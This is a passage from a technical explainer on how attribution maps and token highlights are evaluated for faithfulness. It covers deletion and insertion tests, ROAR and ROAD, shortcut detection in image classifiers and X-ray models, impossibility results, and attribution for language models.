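Map A scores better because it ranks the most influential superpixel first. The score depends only on the ranking, so a map could have the wrong size for every attribution and still score perfectly.

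Petsiuk and colleagues chose a different fill for each test. Insertion starts from a blurred image, because an oval patch of restored pixels on a blank canvas might lead the classifier to predict a balloon. Deletion uses a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contained.

The two tests can also favour different methods. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours sharp maps and insertion favours spread-out ones. The paper prefers deletion because that test starts from the real image, whereas insertion starts far from it.

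Even exact Shapley values can fail the deletion test. In the sickness score, both symptoms have positive values, but removing either one raises the output.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, use two similar measures. Let p be the model's probability for its predicted class, x the text and r the highlighted words:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

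sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction depended on the highlighted words. Low sufficiency is also good, despite the name, because it means those words alone were enough for the prediction.

In an invented example, the model gives a review containing "lovable" and "impressive" a 0.95 probability of being positive. The probability falls to 0.93 if either word is removed and to 0.40 if both are. The other words have no effect.

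| Highlighted words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "lovable" and "impressive" | 0.55 | 0 |
| "lovable" | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| "the" | 0 | 0.55 |

Highlighting only "lovable" gives almost perfect sufficiency but very poor comprehensiveness, because "impressive" still supports the same prediction when "lovable" is removed. A reader who saw only one of the two scores could draw the wrong conclusion.

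DeYoung and colleagues grade a complete ranking of the words by averaging each measure over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens. They compared gradients, attention, LIME and random scores on seven datasets, and LIME did best on both measures in six of them. On film reviews, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. Attention was less faithful than LIME by these measures but more plausible, in that it agreed better with the passages people had marked as evidence. It scored 0.417 for agreement, compared with 0.280 for LIME, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

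### Retraining after removal

Masking pixels makes an image unlike those the model was trained on, so the predicted probability can fall whichever pixels are masked. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) showed this by masking random pixels, which also reduced the model's output.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

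1. Rank the pixels of every training and test picture with the attribution method.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top pixels, from 10 to 90 percent, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. A lower accuracy is better for the method.

Hooker and colleagues used an artificial dataset to show why retraining matters. Only 4 of its 16 input features carried information about the label, and they removed the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made this worst possible ranking look like a good one. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they began removing the useful features.

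A ResNet-50 classified complete ImageNet photographs with 76.68 percent accuracy. Replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels with grey reduced its accuracy to 0.5 percent, but a network trained on such pictures reached 63.53 percent. Most of the original drop therefore came from the first network's unfamiliarity with the grey pixels, not from missing information.

Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse under ROAR than removing pixels at random, and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad didn't help, but two of its variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which uses their variance. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar weakness for Deep SHAP, a Shapley-based method. On small photographs, removing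 pixels in the order ranked by Deep SHAP, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation did not lower accuracy until 70 percent of them were gone.

But ROAR tests a new network, not the one that the maps explain. In the earlier example, the model outputs A, and A and B are always equal. A faithful map gives A all the credit. Once A is removed, a retrained model can use B and be just as accurate, so the faithful map gets the worst possible score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both problems, the change of model and the redundant inputs. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs very likely mattered to the original model, and that testing many levels of removal should reveal the point where the last copy of some information disappears. In this example, that point comes only when B is removed too, and it doesn't show that the original model used A.

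### The shape of the hole

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out another problem with retraining, which is that the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR greys out whichever side the object is on. The new network can then infer the answer from the position of the grey area, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

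Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured this leak in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* by training a network on the masks alone, with no image pixels. With masks from one variant of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80 percent accuracy on ten classes, compared with 85 percent for a network trained on full pictures.

Their replacement, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the holes harder to detect. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours:

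pixel = 1/6 × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours) + a little noise

If neighbouring pixels are missing too, the software solves all their equations together.

Rong and colleagues then ranked eight attribution methods in two ways, by removing the most important pixels first and by removing the least important first. With a fixed fill and retraining, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01, so the best method in one could be the worst in the other. With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.61. The rankings also changed little with retraining, so ROAD skips it. Testing one method took 33 seconds instead of about 65 minutes.

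Greater consistency makes ROAD more useful, but two rankings can agree and both be wrong. The fill also relies on neighbouring pixels having similar colours. A missing word can't be filled in by averaging the words around it, so ROAD works only for images, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out.

### Blurred maps score better

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring the maps usually improves their scores in both tests. The average score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and in 78 of 81 under ROAD, although blurring uses neither the picture nor the network and so cannot add any information about the network.

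The likely reason is the shape of the removed area. Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph in two ways, neither of which depended on the network or the picture's content. After retraining, accuracy was 71 percent when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28 percent when they formed one random rectangle. When the missing pixels are scattered, the remaining ones are enough to reveal what is missing, while a rectangle can cover a whole bird. This may also help explain the ROAR results, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful variants seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels that were more scattered.

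Song and colleagues also prove that a map can lose all its information about the model and still get a better score. In their example, a picture has two independent pixels and the label depends only on the first. One map shows which pixel a given model relies on, which is sometimes the second. Another map always ranks the first pixel higher, regardless of the model. The second map scores better under ROAR because it always removes the pixel that determines the label.

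Blurring might make a noisy map more useful by averaging out random errors, so some of the gains from it may be real. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how smooth each method's maps are along with its score, but they do not advise giving up ROAR or ROAD.

### The fill in a breast MRI study

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested how much the fill used to replace removed image regions matters in a medical setting. They used 1,022 MRI samples, each showing a single breast and labeled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". The test set had 116 samples. The classifier was a vision transformer with 57 percent accuracy. They compared seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, attention rollout and a gradient-based version of rollout.

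They ran the deletion test with four ways of removing a patch. Black and white fills used values beyond any in the test scans. A milder fill used the darkest value in each scan. Attention masking stopped the transformer from using the patch at all. These are some of the areas under the curve, where lower is better:

| Order of removal | Black | White | Scan's darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
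| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM is hardly better than random removal, and the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap. It is far better with attention masking, mainly because the score for random removal rises from 0.355 to 0.512 while Grad-CAM's score barely changes. All the scores with black patches are close to one third, about what a three-class model would produce if it could no longer tell the scans apart. The black patches probably ruined the prediction almost at once, wherever they were placed.

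Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the fill. Their deletion results support a narrower conclusion, since Grad-CAM and gradient rollout were the best two with every fill. The fill mainly affected whether the maps looked better than chance. Researchers who used only black patches could therefore have dismissed maps that researchers using a different fill would have recommended.

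A method's score also depends on whether its map is specific to one class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its score with attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random. Attention rollout, which ignores the class, scored 0.413. That is much worse than Grad-CAM's usual score, but better than its score when neither method's map depends on the class. The study covers one task and one moderately accurate model, so the methods may rank differently elsewhere.

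### Language models and the number of words kept

Deleting words from a prompt also creates unusual inputs. Soft-masking scores try to reduce this problem by using the attributions as probabilities. If a word has an attribution of 0.7, its embedding stays in place 70 percent of the time and becomes all zeros otherwise. Let d be the distance between the model's next-token probabilities for the original text and for the altered one, and d₀ the same distance when every embedding is zero. The soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness are:

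Soft-NS = max(0, d₀ − d) / d₀, when high attributions keep words

Soft-NC = d / d₀, when high attributions remove words

Higher scores are better on both measures. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that methods score higher when they give high numbers to many words. On film reviews with a Llama model, random attributions kept 80 words on average, while most of the established methods kept between 8 and 21. Random attributions had a Soft-NS of 0.132, compared with 0.089 for the best established method. Only Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, scored higher, at 0.138, and it kept 62 words.

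Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share of words, π. It raises each attribution s to a power α, which it chooses so that

average of s^α = π

For example, attributions of 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04 average 0.22. With α = 0.5, they become 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, which average 0.4 and keep the same order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and use the area under the resulting curve.

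With the corrected scores, random attributions now had the lowest average sufficiency for both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B across five datasets, as one would hope, and no method was clearly best. Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness for both models, but its lead is weak evidence that it is better. For one model it scored 0.520, compared with 0.517 for DeepLIFT and 0.499 for random attributions. For the other it scored 0.919, compared with 0.887 for DeepLIFT, but that lead came entirely from one dataset of yes-or-no questions. On the other four datasets it averaged about 0.55, slightly below the 0.57 for plain attention.

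In Huang and Chan's curves for one set of film reviews, most methods beat random attributions only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan don't know whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the methods rank the top words in the wrong order.

### Grading removal by removal

Many of the methods that do well on these tests also make their maps by removing parts of the input. RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced along with deletion and insertion, hides random parts of a picture thousands of times and gives each pixel the model's average output over the versions in which that pixel stays visible. LIME, which did best on most of DeYoung and colleagues' datasets, deletes words. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, by Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), presents a method for language models that includes the effect of masking each token in its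 attributions. They tested it using soft-masking scores without Huang and Chan's correction, so its lead over other methods may partly reflect how many words each one kept.

*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) shows that, for each such test, a search procedure can find the map with the best score. In its experiments, searching for high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency produced explanations that did at least as well as LIME's. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) also searches for explanations that do well on these two measures. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) instead trains the classifier so that its maps get better insertion and deletion scores.

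Searching directly for the words a model's prediction depends on is reasonable, and *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* recommends it. The circularity is harmful when the map and the test share the same artifact. For example, a patch of sky may get a high attribution because blacking it out makes the photograph look unnatural. A deletion test that also uses black patches will confirm the mistake. A test with a different fill could expose it, and tests with planted cues avoid the problem by comparing maps with a known answer.

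The tests are also an unfair way to judge methods that don't measure the effect of removing parts of the input. A gradient map shows how tiny changes to the input affect the prediction, and it can show this exactly yet score badly on deletion.

### What a good score establishes

If removing the parts a method highlights changes the prediction clearly more than removing random parts, and the model handles whatever replaces them well, the method's maps tend to find parts that affect the output. This result is an average over many inputs, so any single map may still be wrong. It also doesn't show what the model used those parts for.

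Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, offer a sufficiency guarantee for new pictures. They use a set of calibration pictures to choose a cut-off for the attributions, then keep the pixels above it and replace the rest with a fixed baseline value. With this cut-off, the predicted class should change in no more than a chosen share of new pictures, such as 10 percent, provided these come from the same source as the calibration pictures. Even random attributions can meet this guarantee by keeping nearly the whole picture, so methods should be compared by how small a region they need. The guarantee applies only to the chosen baseline, and the model may also have used parts outside the region.

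When a network keeps its prediction with only a few pixels visible, this is weak evidence that those pixels explain the prediction, because the positions of the grey pixels can also influence the network. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) searched for masks that would support a wrong answer. For a photograph of a bird, the network gave "bird" a probability of at least 0.99 and "frog" at most 0.00001. They still found a mask with an insertion score of 0.71 for "frog", which would count as a good explanation by the usual standard.

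They therefore ask for a map for every plausible label, not just the predicted one, and check that each label's insertion score is close to the probability the network gave it for the full picture. A method fails this check if its map for "frog" in the bird photograph gets a high insertion score, even if it does well on "bird".

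## Can a map reveal that a model relies on a shortcut?

A model that relies on a shortcut can still score well on test images if they contain the same misleading cue as the training images. An attribution map can sometimes expose the shortcut by highlighting a part of the image that has nothing to do with the task.

### A horse classifier and a copyright tag

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes that researchers long used to compare image classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used it to examine a deep network and a Fisher vector model. The Fisher vector model is an older design that feeds statistics about small local patterns into a simple classifier. The two had almost equal average precision at finding horses, 81.6 percent for the network and 80.5 percent for the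 Fisher vector model.

Layer-wise relevance propagation was used to make a map for each of the two models. The network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's map was brightest in the lower left corner, where the photograph had a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed in almost a decade.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model classified the image as a horse. These edits are stronger evidence than the map because they show directly that the tag changes the answer.

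Researchers call models that rely on shortcuts "Clever Hans" predictors. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but had learned to read the questioner's facial expressions. He couldn't answer when he couldn't see the person's face.

The deep network had a shortcut too: it used the padding around pictures as evidence for aeroplanes. The network accepted only square pictures, so the software padded the edges, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. People who looked through maps for all 20 classes missed this. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it with SpRAy, a method that groups a model's maps by similar patterns, and confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the output. A person still has to look at each group and recognise what is wrong.

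Later methods also combine maps from many images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up attributions within meaningful parts of each image, and the method detected shortcuts that occurred in only a small fraction of images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) warns that pooling maps over a dataset assumes that the shortcut is in the same place each time, so it groups recurring spatial patterns instead.

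### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system from similar data. The 112,120 negative X-rays came from a single US hospital, while the 408 positive ones came from scientific publications and websites. The network could use any consistent difference between the two sources as a shortcut. It lost half of its predictive performance when tested on X-rays from Spain.

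They made maps with Expected Gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. Some highlighted the lungs, but the maps also frequently highlighted laterality markers (letters that show the left or right side of the body), the edges of the image, and the area around the shoulders.

To test the markers' effect, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The logit for COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive X-ray and rose by 13.85 for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive X-ray's logit by more than the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative one's by more. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image raised the logit by 6.57.

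They also tested other explanations for the poor results in Spain. Simpler networks lost as much performance. The gap also remained when they counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the network's performance came from real signs of disease. This conclusion is less certain than the effect of the markers, because some shortcuts, such as the patient's position, also work in the Spanish data, and the study did not measure how much of the remaining performance they explain. Similar problems were common, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models.

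### Planting a cue

Cases where a map revealed a shortcut don't show how often maps miss one, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed. Researchers can measure this by planting a cue in the training data and checking whether the maps highlight it.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, tests whether maps reveal a shortcut by adding a white square of 5 by 5 pixels to the top left corner of every automobile picture used in training, but never to pictures of cats. On test pictures with the square, the brightest point fell on the square in 96 percent of gradient maps and 100 percent of Grad-CAM maps. On pictures without the square, the brightest point still fell in that corner in 56 percent of gradient maps and 92 percent of Grad-CAM maps. The model could treat an empty corner as evidence against "automobile", so these are not necessarily false alarms.

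Measuring false alarms requires a second model that ignores the cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained such pairs of models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The hand X-ray models estimated the patient's stage of growth, and the planted cue was a hospital tag on every picture from before puberty. The researchers counted a model as relying on a cue if adding the cue to other pictures switched more than 85 percent of its answers to the matching class, and as ignoring the cue if no more than 10 percent switched.

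They then measured how similar each map was to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The scores below are structural similarities, not rates. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

| Data and model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, model uses the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
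| Hands, model ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, model uses the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, model ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag both when the model used it and when the model ignored it. On the dog photographs, the scores for the two models were almost the same, and for plain gradients the score was even higher for the model that ignored the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it.

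A user who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at pictures without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two models' maps for such pictures. For the hand X-rays, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. The low scores mean the maps differed, but the difference would not lead anyone to the tag, because the tag is not in the picture and any two networks may have somewhat different maps. The researchers also planted a blurred background as a cue, and they had trouble finding it with any of the four methods even when they knew what to look for. In an accompanying user study, people who weren't told about the cue did not conclusively reject the faulty models, whichever type of explanation they saw.

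One recommendation is to use attributions to confirm that a model relies on a suspected visible cue, by taking images that contain the cue and making maps for the class the cue predicts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may also detect unknown cues.

### Making sure that the model uses the cue

Planting a cue doesn't guarantee that the model relies on it alone, since the original object may still predict the label. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) dealt with this by randomly labeling photographs of two similar bird species. They then altered only the photographs with a positive label, using a watermark, blur, noise, or a change of brightness or hue in part of the picture. Since the bird did not predict the label, a model could be accurate only by using the alteration.

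They trained 100 models this way, and 70 percent of them were right on more than 95 percent of test pictures. Nearly all the attribution should then fall inside the altered region. SHAP did best of five methods, placing an average of 69 percent of its attribution in altered regions that covered 40 percent of the picture. Random attributions would place about 40 percent there, so SHAP got only about halfway from chance to a perfect score.

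The methods usually detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. If a model answers "negative" because there is no watermark, a correct map has to highlight an empty area. Removal methods do this poorly because they can hide a watermark but can't easily add one.

Zhou and colleagues also made the label match the bird's species with probability r. They used the Shapley value to calculate how much credit the alteration should get for the model's accuracy. If r is 0.8, accuracy is 50 percent with no information, at most 80 percent with the bird alone, and 100 percent with the alteration alone or with both. Adding the alteration first raises accuracy by 50 points, and adding it after the bird raises accuracy by at least 20. The Shapley value averages these two gains, so the alteration gets at least 35 of the 50 points, or 70 percent of the credit. In general, its minimum share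 is 1.5 − r, which falls as the bird becomes more informative. SHAP's attributions to the alteration also fell as r rose for watermarks, but not for the other alterations.

In a test on text, they gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A recurrent network with attention was right more than 97 percent of the time. The articles made up 7.9 percent of the words and received 8.6 percent of the attention, hardly more than chance. As in Jain and Wallace's film reviews, neighbouring words may have carried the information, but a reader of the map would still not notice the articles. Models that first select some words and then classify only those did much better, selecting the articles almost perfectly. But when only some articles were informative, these models often selected the uninformative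 ones too.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test a method before using it to examine a real model. The test is to train a model that has to use a known cue and check that the maps highlight it.

A trained model may also use only part of a planted cue. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on pictures with informative objects in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100 percent accuracy without using the objects in the centre. A map that left the centre blank would have been right, but it would have failed a test based on the assumption that the network used all the objects. This is why they set the weights of their AttributionLab networks by hand.

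Whether a method passed with those networks depended on small choices. The background colour was a very dark grey (20 on a scale from 0 to 255). Integrated gradients passed with a baseline of exactly this colour and failed with a black one. LIME passed with superpixels from one segmentation program and failed with those from another. Nobody knows the correct baseline or superpixels for an ordinary photograph.

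### Varying how common the cue is

Some recent tests plant the cue in different shares of the training pictures to check whether the maps track how much a model relies on it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) adds a patch to training pictures so that a network learns to classify ships with the patch as dogs. Its method traces a mistake back to pixels in the training pictures. As the patch became more common, a growing share of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside it.

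*Hide and Seek* (2026) adds a class-specific block of colour to between 0 and 100 percent of the training pictures. It measures the network's reliance on the block by how much accuracy falls when the block is missing. If an attribution method works, its scores for the real content of the picture should fall as accuracy on pictures without the block falls.

### Why SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than guessing

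Better software might fix some of these failures, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that applies even to exact calculations. The limit covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

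The theorem is about how a model behaves near the actual input. For example, does the output change if a watermark pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker? Suppose a user answers yes or no by applying some rule to the pixel's attribution. Sensitivity is the probability of answering yes when the output does change, and specificity is the probability of answering no when it doesn't. Both refer to the worst case among all the models under consideration. The theorem states that

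specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each, and always answering yes gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Both strategies reach the limit, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee anything better.

Four invented models, each with a single pixel as input, show why. The pixel's brightness x is 0.8, and the baseline is 0. Since there is only one pixel, completeness requires its attribution to equal the model's output at 0.8 minus its output at 0.

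| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.7 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 0.9 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the smaller of x and 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B: 0.75x | 0 | 0.525 | 0.6 | 0.675 | 0.6 |
| C: always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: rises to 0.4 at x = 0.4, then falls | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |

A and B have the same attribution, 0.6, but only B responds to a small change in the pixel. C and D both have an attribution of zero, but only D responds. If a rule predicts a response 80 percent of the time when the attribution is 0.6, it will be right about B 80 percent of the time and right about A only 20 percent of the time. These two accuracies add up to 100 percent however often the rule predicts a response.

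The general proof works the same way. It keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes the function farther away, where the baseline lies, so that the attribution takes any desired value. This requires a class of models that includes piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks do.

The theorem leaves several cases open:

- If the model is linear, most attribution methods describe it correctly.
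- Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them. For sufficiently small changes, they are reliable.
- The baseline must lie outside the range of changes in question. In the table, 0.6 is exactly how much A and B lose if the pixel turns black. With several interacting pixels, even this can fail, as the sickness score showed.
- The theorem is about the worst case, and the networks that training actually produces might be easier to read.

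Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a simple family of curves, between 25 and 50 percent of the time the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction for a small change. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attribution methods could be used to detect when the output was unusually sensitive to a given input. SHAP and integrated gradients almost always performed about as well as guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method performed about as well as guessing.

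The image test was demanding because it concerned single pixels, while a watermark covers many. SHAP also hid pixels in groups, so it could hardly distinguish one pixel from its neighbours. The results therefore don't rule out that a map can point to a tag, but they mean that a map alone can't establish how the model would respond if the tag changed.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. To find out whether a pixel matters, a user can try random values within the chosen range and answer yes if any of them changes the output by more than a threshold ε. If the pixel has no effect, the answer is never yes, so specificity is 1. After n runs, sensitivity is

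1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the largest change in the pixel and L is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the pixel. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, each run has a 40 percent chance of revealing the effect, and five runs bring sensitivity to 92 percent.

They calculate that testing ten watermark pixels together with a sensitivity above 90 percent takes roughly 20,000 runs, because the model might respond only to a rare combination of values. Testing one particular change, such as cutting the tag out of a horse photograph, takes one extra run, but it shows only the effect of that edit on that photograph.

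### Location is not content

Even a perfect map shows only where the important pixels are. In the bird experiment, the planted cue could be a change of hue or brightness, or a blur. The ideal map would be the same for all three if they covered the same part of the picture. Likewise, a network may recognise a square by its whole area, its straight sides or its corners, and a coarse map would highlight the square in every case.

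An attribution map shows where a model responds but not which property it responds to, and this matters most when the highlighted place looks right. A doctor might judge a mole by its irregular border, while a model that highlights the same mole could be responding to its colour. Red patches on the lungs could reflect the cloudy areas that COVID-19 causes or the contrast setting of the X-ray machine. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that positive and negative pictures in COVIDx, a public collection of chest X-rays, differed in sharpness and contrast. It tested this by checking whether networks that each detect one such property could tell the two groups apart. Sharpness and contrast affect the whole picture, so a highlighted patch could not identify them as the cue.

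Some cues are also invisible to people. For example, networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, but clinicians generally can't. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method for testing whether a diagnostic model uses such a cue. It compares the model with two others, one trained for the same diagnosis on data balanced by sex and one trained to predict sex. For each model, it ranks the regions of every test image by attribution and takes each region's median rank. If the diagnostic model uses sex as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble the sex predictor's.

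Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on celebrity photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans. The correlations changed with how strongly sex and the label were linked in the training data. But two models can rely on the same region for different reasons, so similar rankings suggest a shortcut but don't prove it. They found better evidence by weakening the suspicious regions in test pictures, which improved accuracy for the group the model did worst on. OSCAR requires the auditor to suspect a particular attribute and have labels for it.

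### Experiments that separate the explanations

The map that highlights the egret's neck fits a classifier that uses shape, colour or texture. Editing one property at a time separates these explanations, because each predicts a different result:

| Edit | If shape matters | If colour matters | If texture matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tint the neck pink | Little change | Score falls | Little change |
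| Shorten the neck | Score falls | Little change | Little change |
| Smooth the feathers | Little change | Little change | Score falls |

If two edits each lower the score, the classifier may use both properties. If no single edit lowers it, either property may be enough by itself, and the next step is to combine edits. An edit can also lower the score by making the picture look unnatural. Comparing it with similar edits elsewhere in the picture, as DeGrave and colleagues did with their random patches, helps rule this out.

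When there is no obvious property to edit, an image generator can suggest some. DeGrave and colleagues trained one to turn negative chest X-rays into ones that looked positive, and the reverse. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of disease, but often also added or removed markers and altered the edges of the picture. The classifier reliably changed its answer for these counterfactual images. But the generator had learned how the two sets of X-rays differed, not what the classifier used, and it changed several things at once. Swapping only the markers was therefore still necessary to test whether the classifier relied on them.

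The same approach works for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In *EDCT-Bench*, Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) ask a model to explain its answer, edit something the explanation mentions and ask again. In one example, the model cited a racket's strings to explain its answer. After the researchers replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still mentioned strings. An unchanged answer can be correct if enough other evidence remains, but the new explanation must fit the edited picture.

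Ding and colleagues ran the test on 300 pairs of pictures and questions. The score is the average share of edits after which both the answer and the explanation were consistent with the new picture. Six models scored between 0.44 and 0.60, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, scored highest. A language model judged the replies, and with a different judge Gemini's score was about 0.54. The test examines explanations in words, not attribution maps, but a researcher could make the same kind of edits to the regions that a map highlights. Ding and colleagues caution that passing shows only that these edits revealed no inconsistency, not that the explanation describes the model's internal process.

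New data can test for a shortcut without artificial edits, especially pictures that show an object outside its usual surroundings. The Fisher vector model recognised boats mainly by the water around them, and when Lapuschkin and colleagues gave it a picture of a shipwreck on land, the model classified it as an aeroplane. A general test at another hospital is less specific, because a drop in accuracy shows that something in the old data was misleading but doesn't identify the cue. If accuracy holds up, the model may still be using a shortcut that exists at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could detect a patient's sex in X-rays from new hospitals too, so a COVID-19 model could exploit a difference in infection rates between men and women and still pass the test.

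## What do highlighted tokens show about a language model that writes out its reasoning?

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. An attribution plot for such a model needs a single number to represent a long text. It also requires a choice about how to treat the written steps, since the model produces them as output and then uses them as input for everything that follows.

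### One token or a whole answer

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so software can explain its choice of token just as it explains a classifier's choice of class. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* uses the eight-token question "Is this the Krusty Krab?" The most likely next token is "No", with a probability of about 36 percent. The software usually explains the logarithm of this probability, here −1.02, and the plot shows how much each of the eight tokens raises or lowers it. In a longer answer, each token gets its own set of attributions. When the software explains the answer's second token, it keeps "No" in place and hides only parts of the question.

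Researchers can produce a single set of highlights on the question for the whole answer by adding up the log probabilities of the answer's tokens, which gives the log probability of the complete answer. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) extended SHAP to give one set of attributions for an output of several tokens. It used only 2p + 1 random subsets of a prompt with p tokens, which is 41 of about a million possible subsets for a 20-token prompt.

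*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* compares two probabilities of the answer:

score = ln [ P(answer, given the prompt) / P(answer, given the prompt with one token unknown) ]

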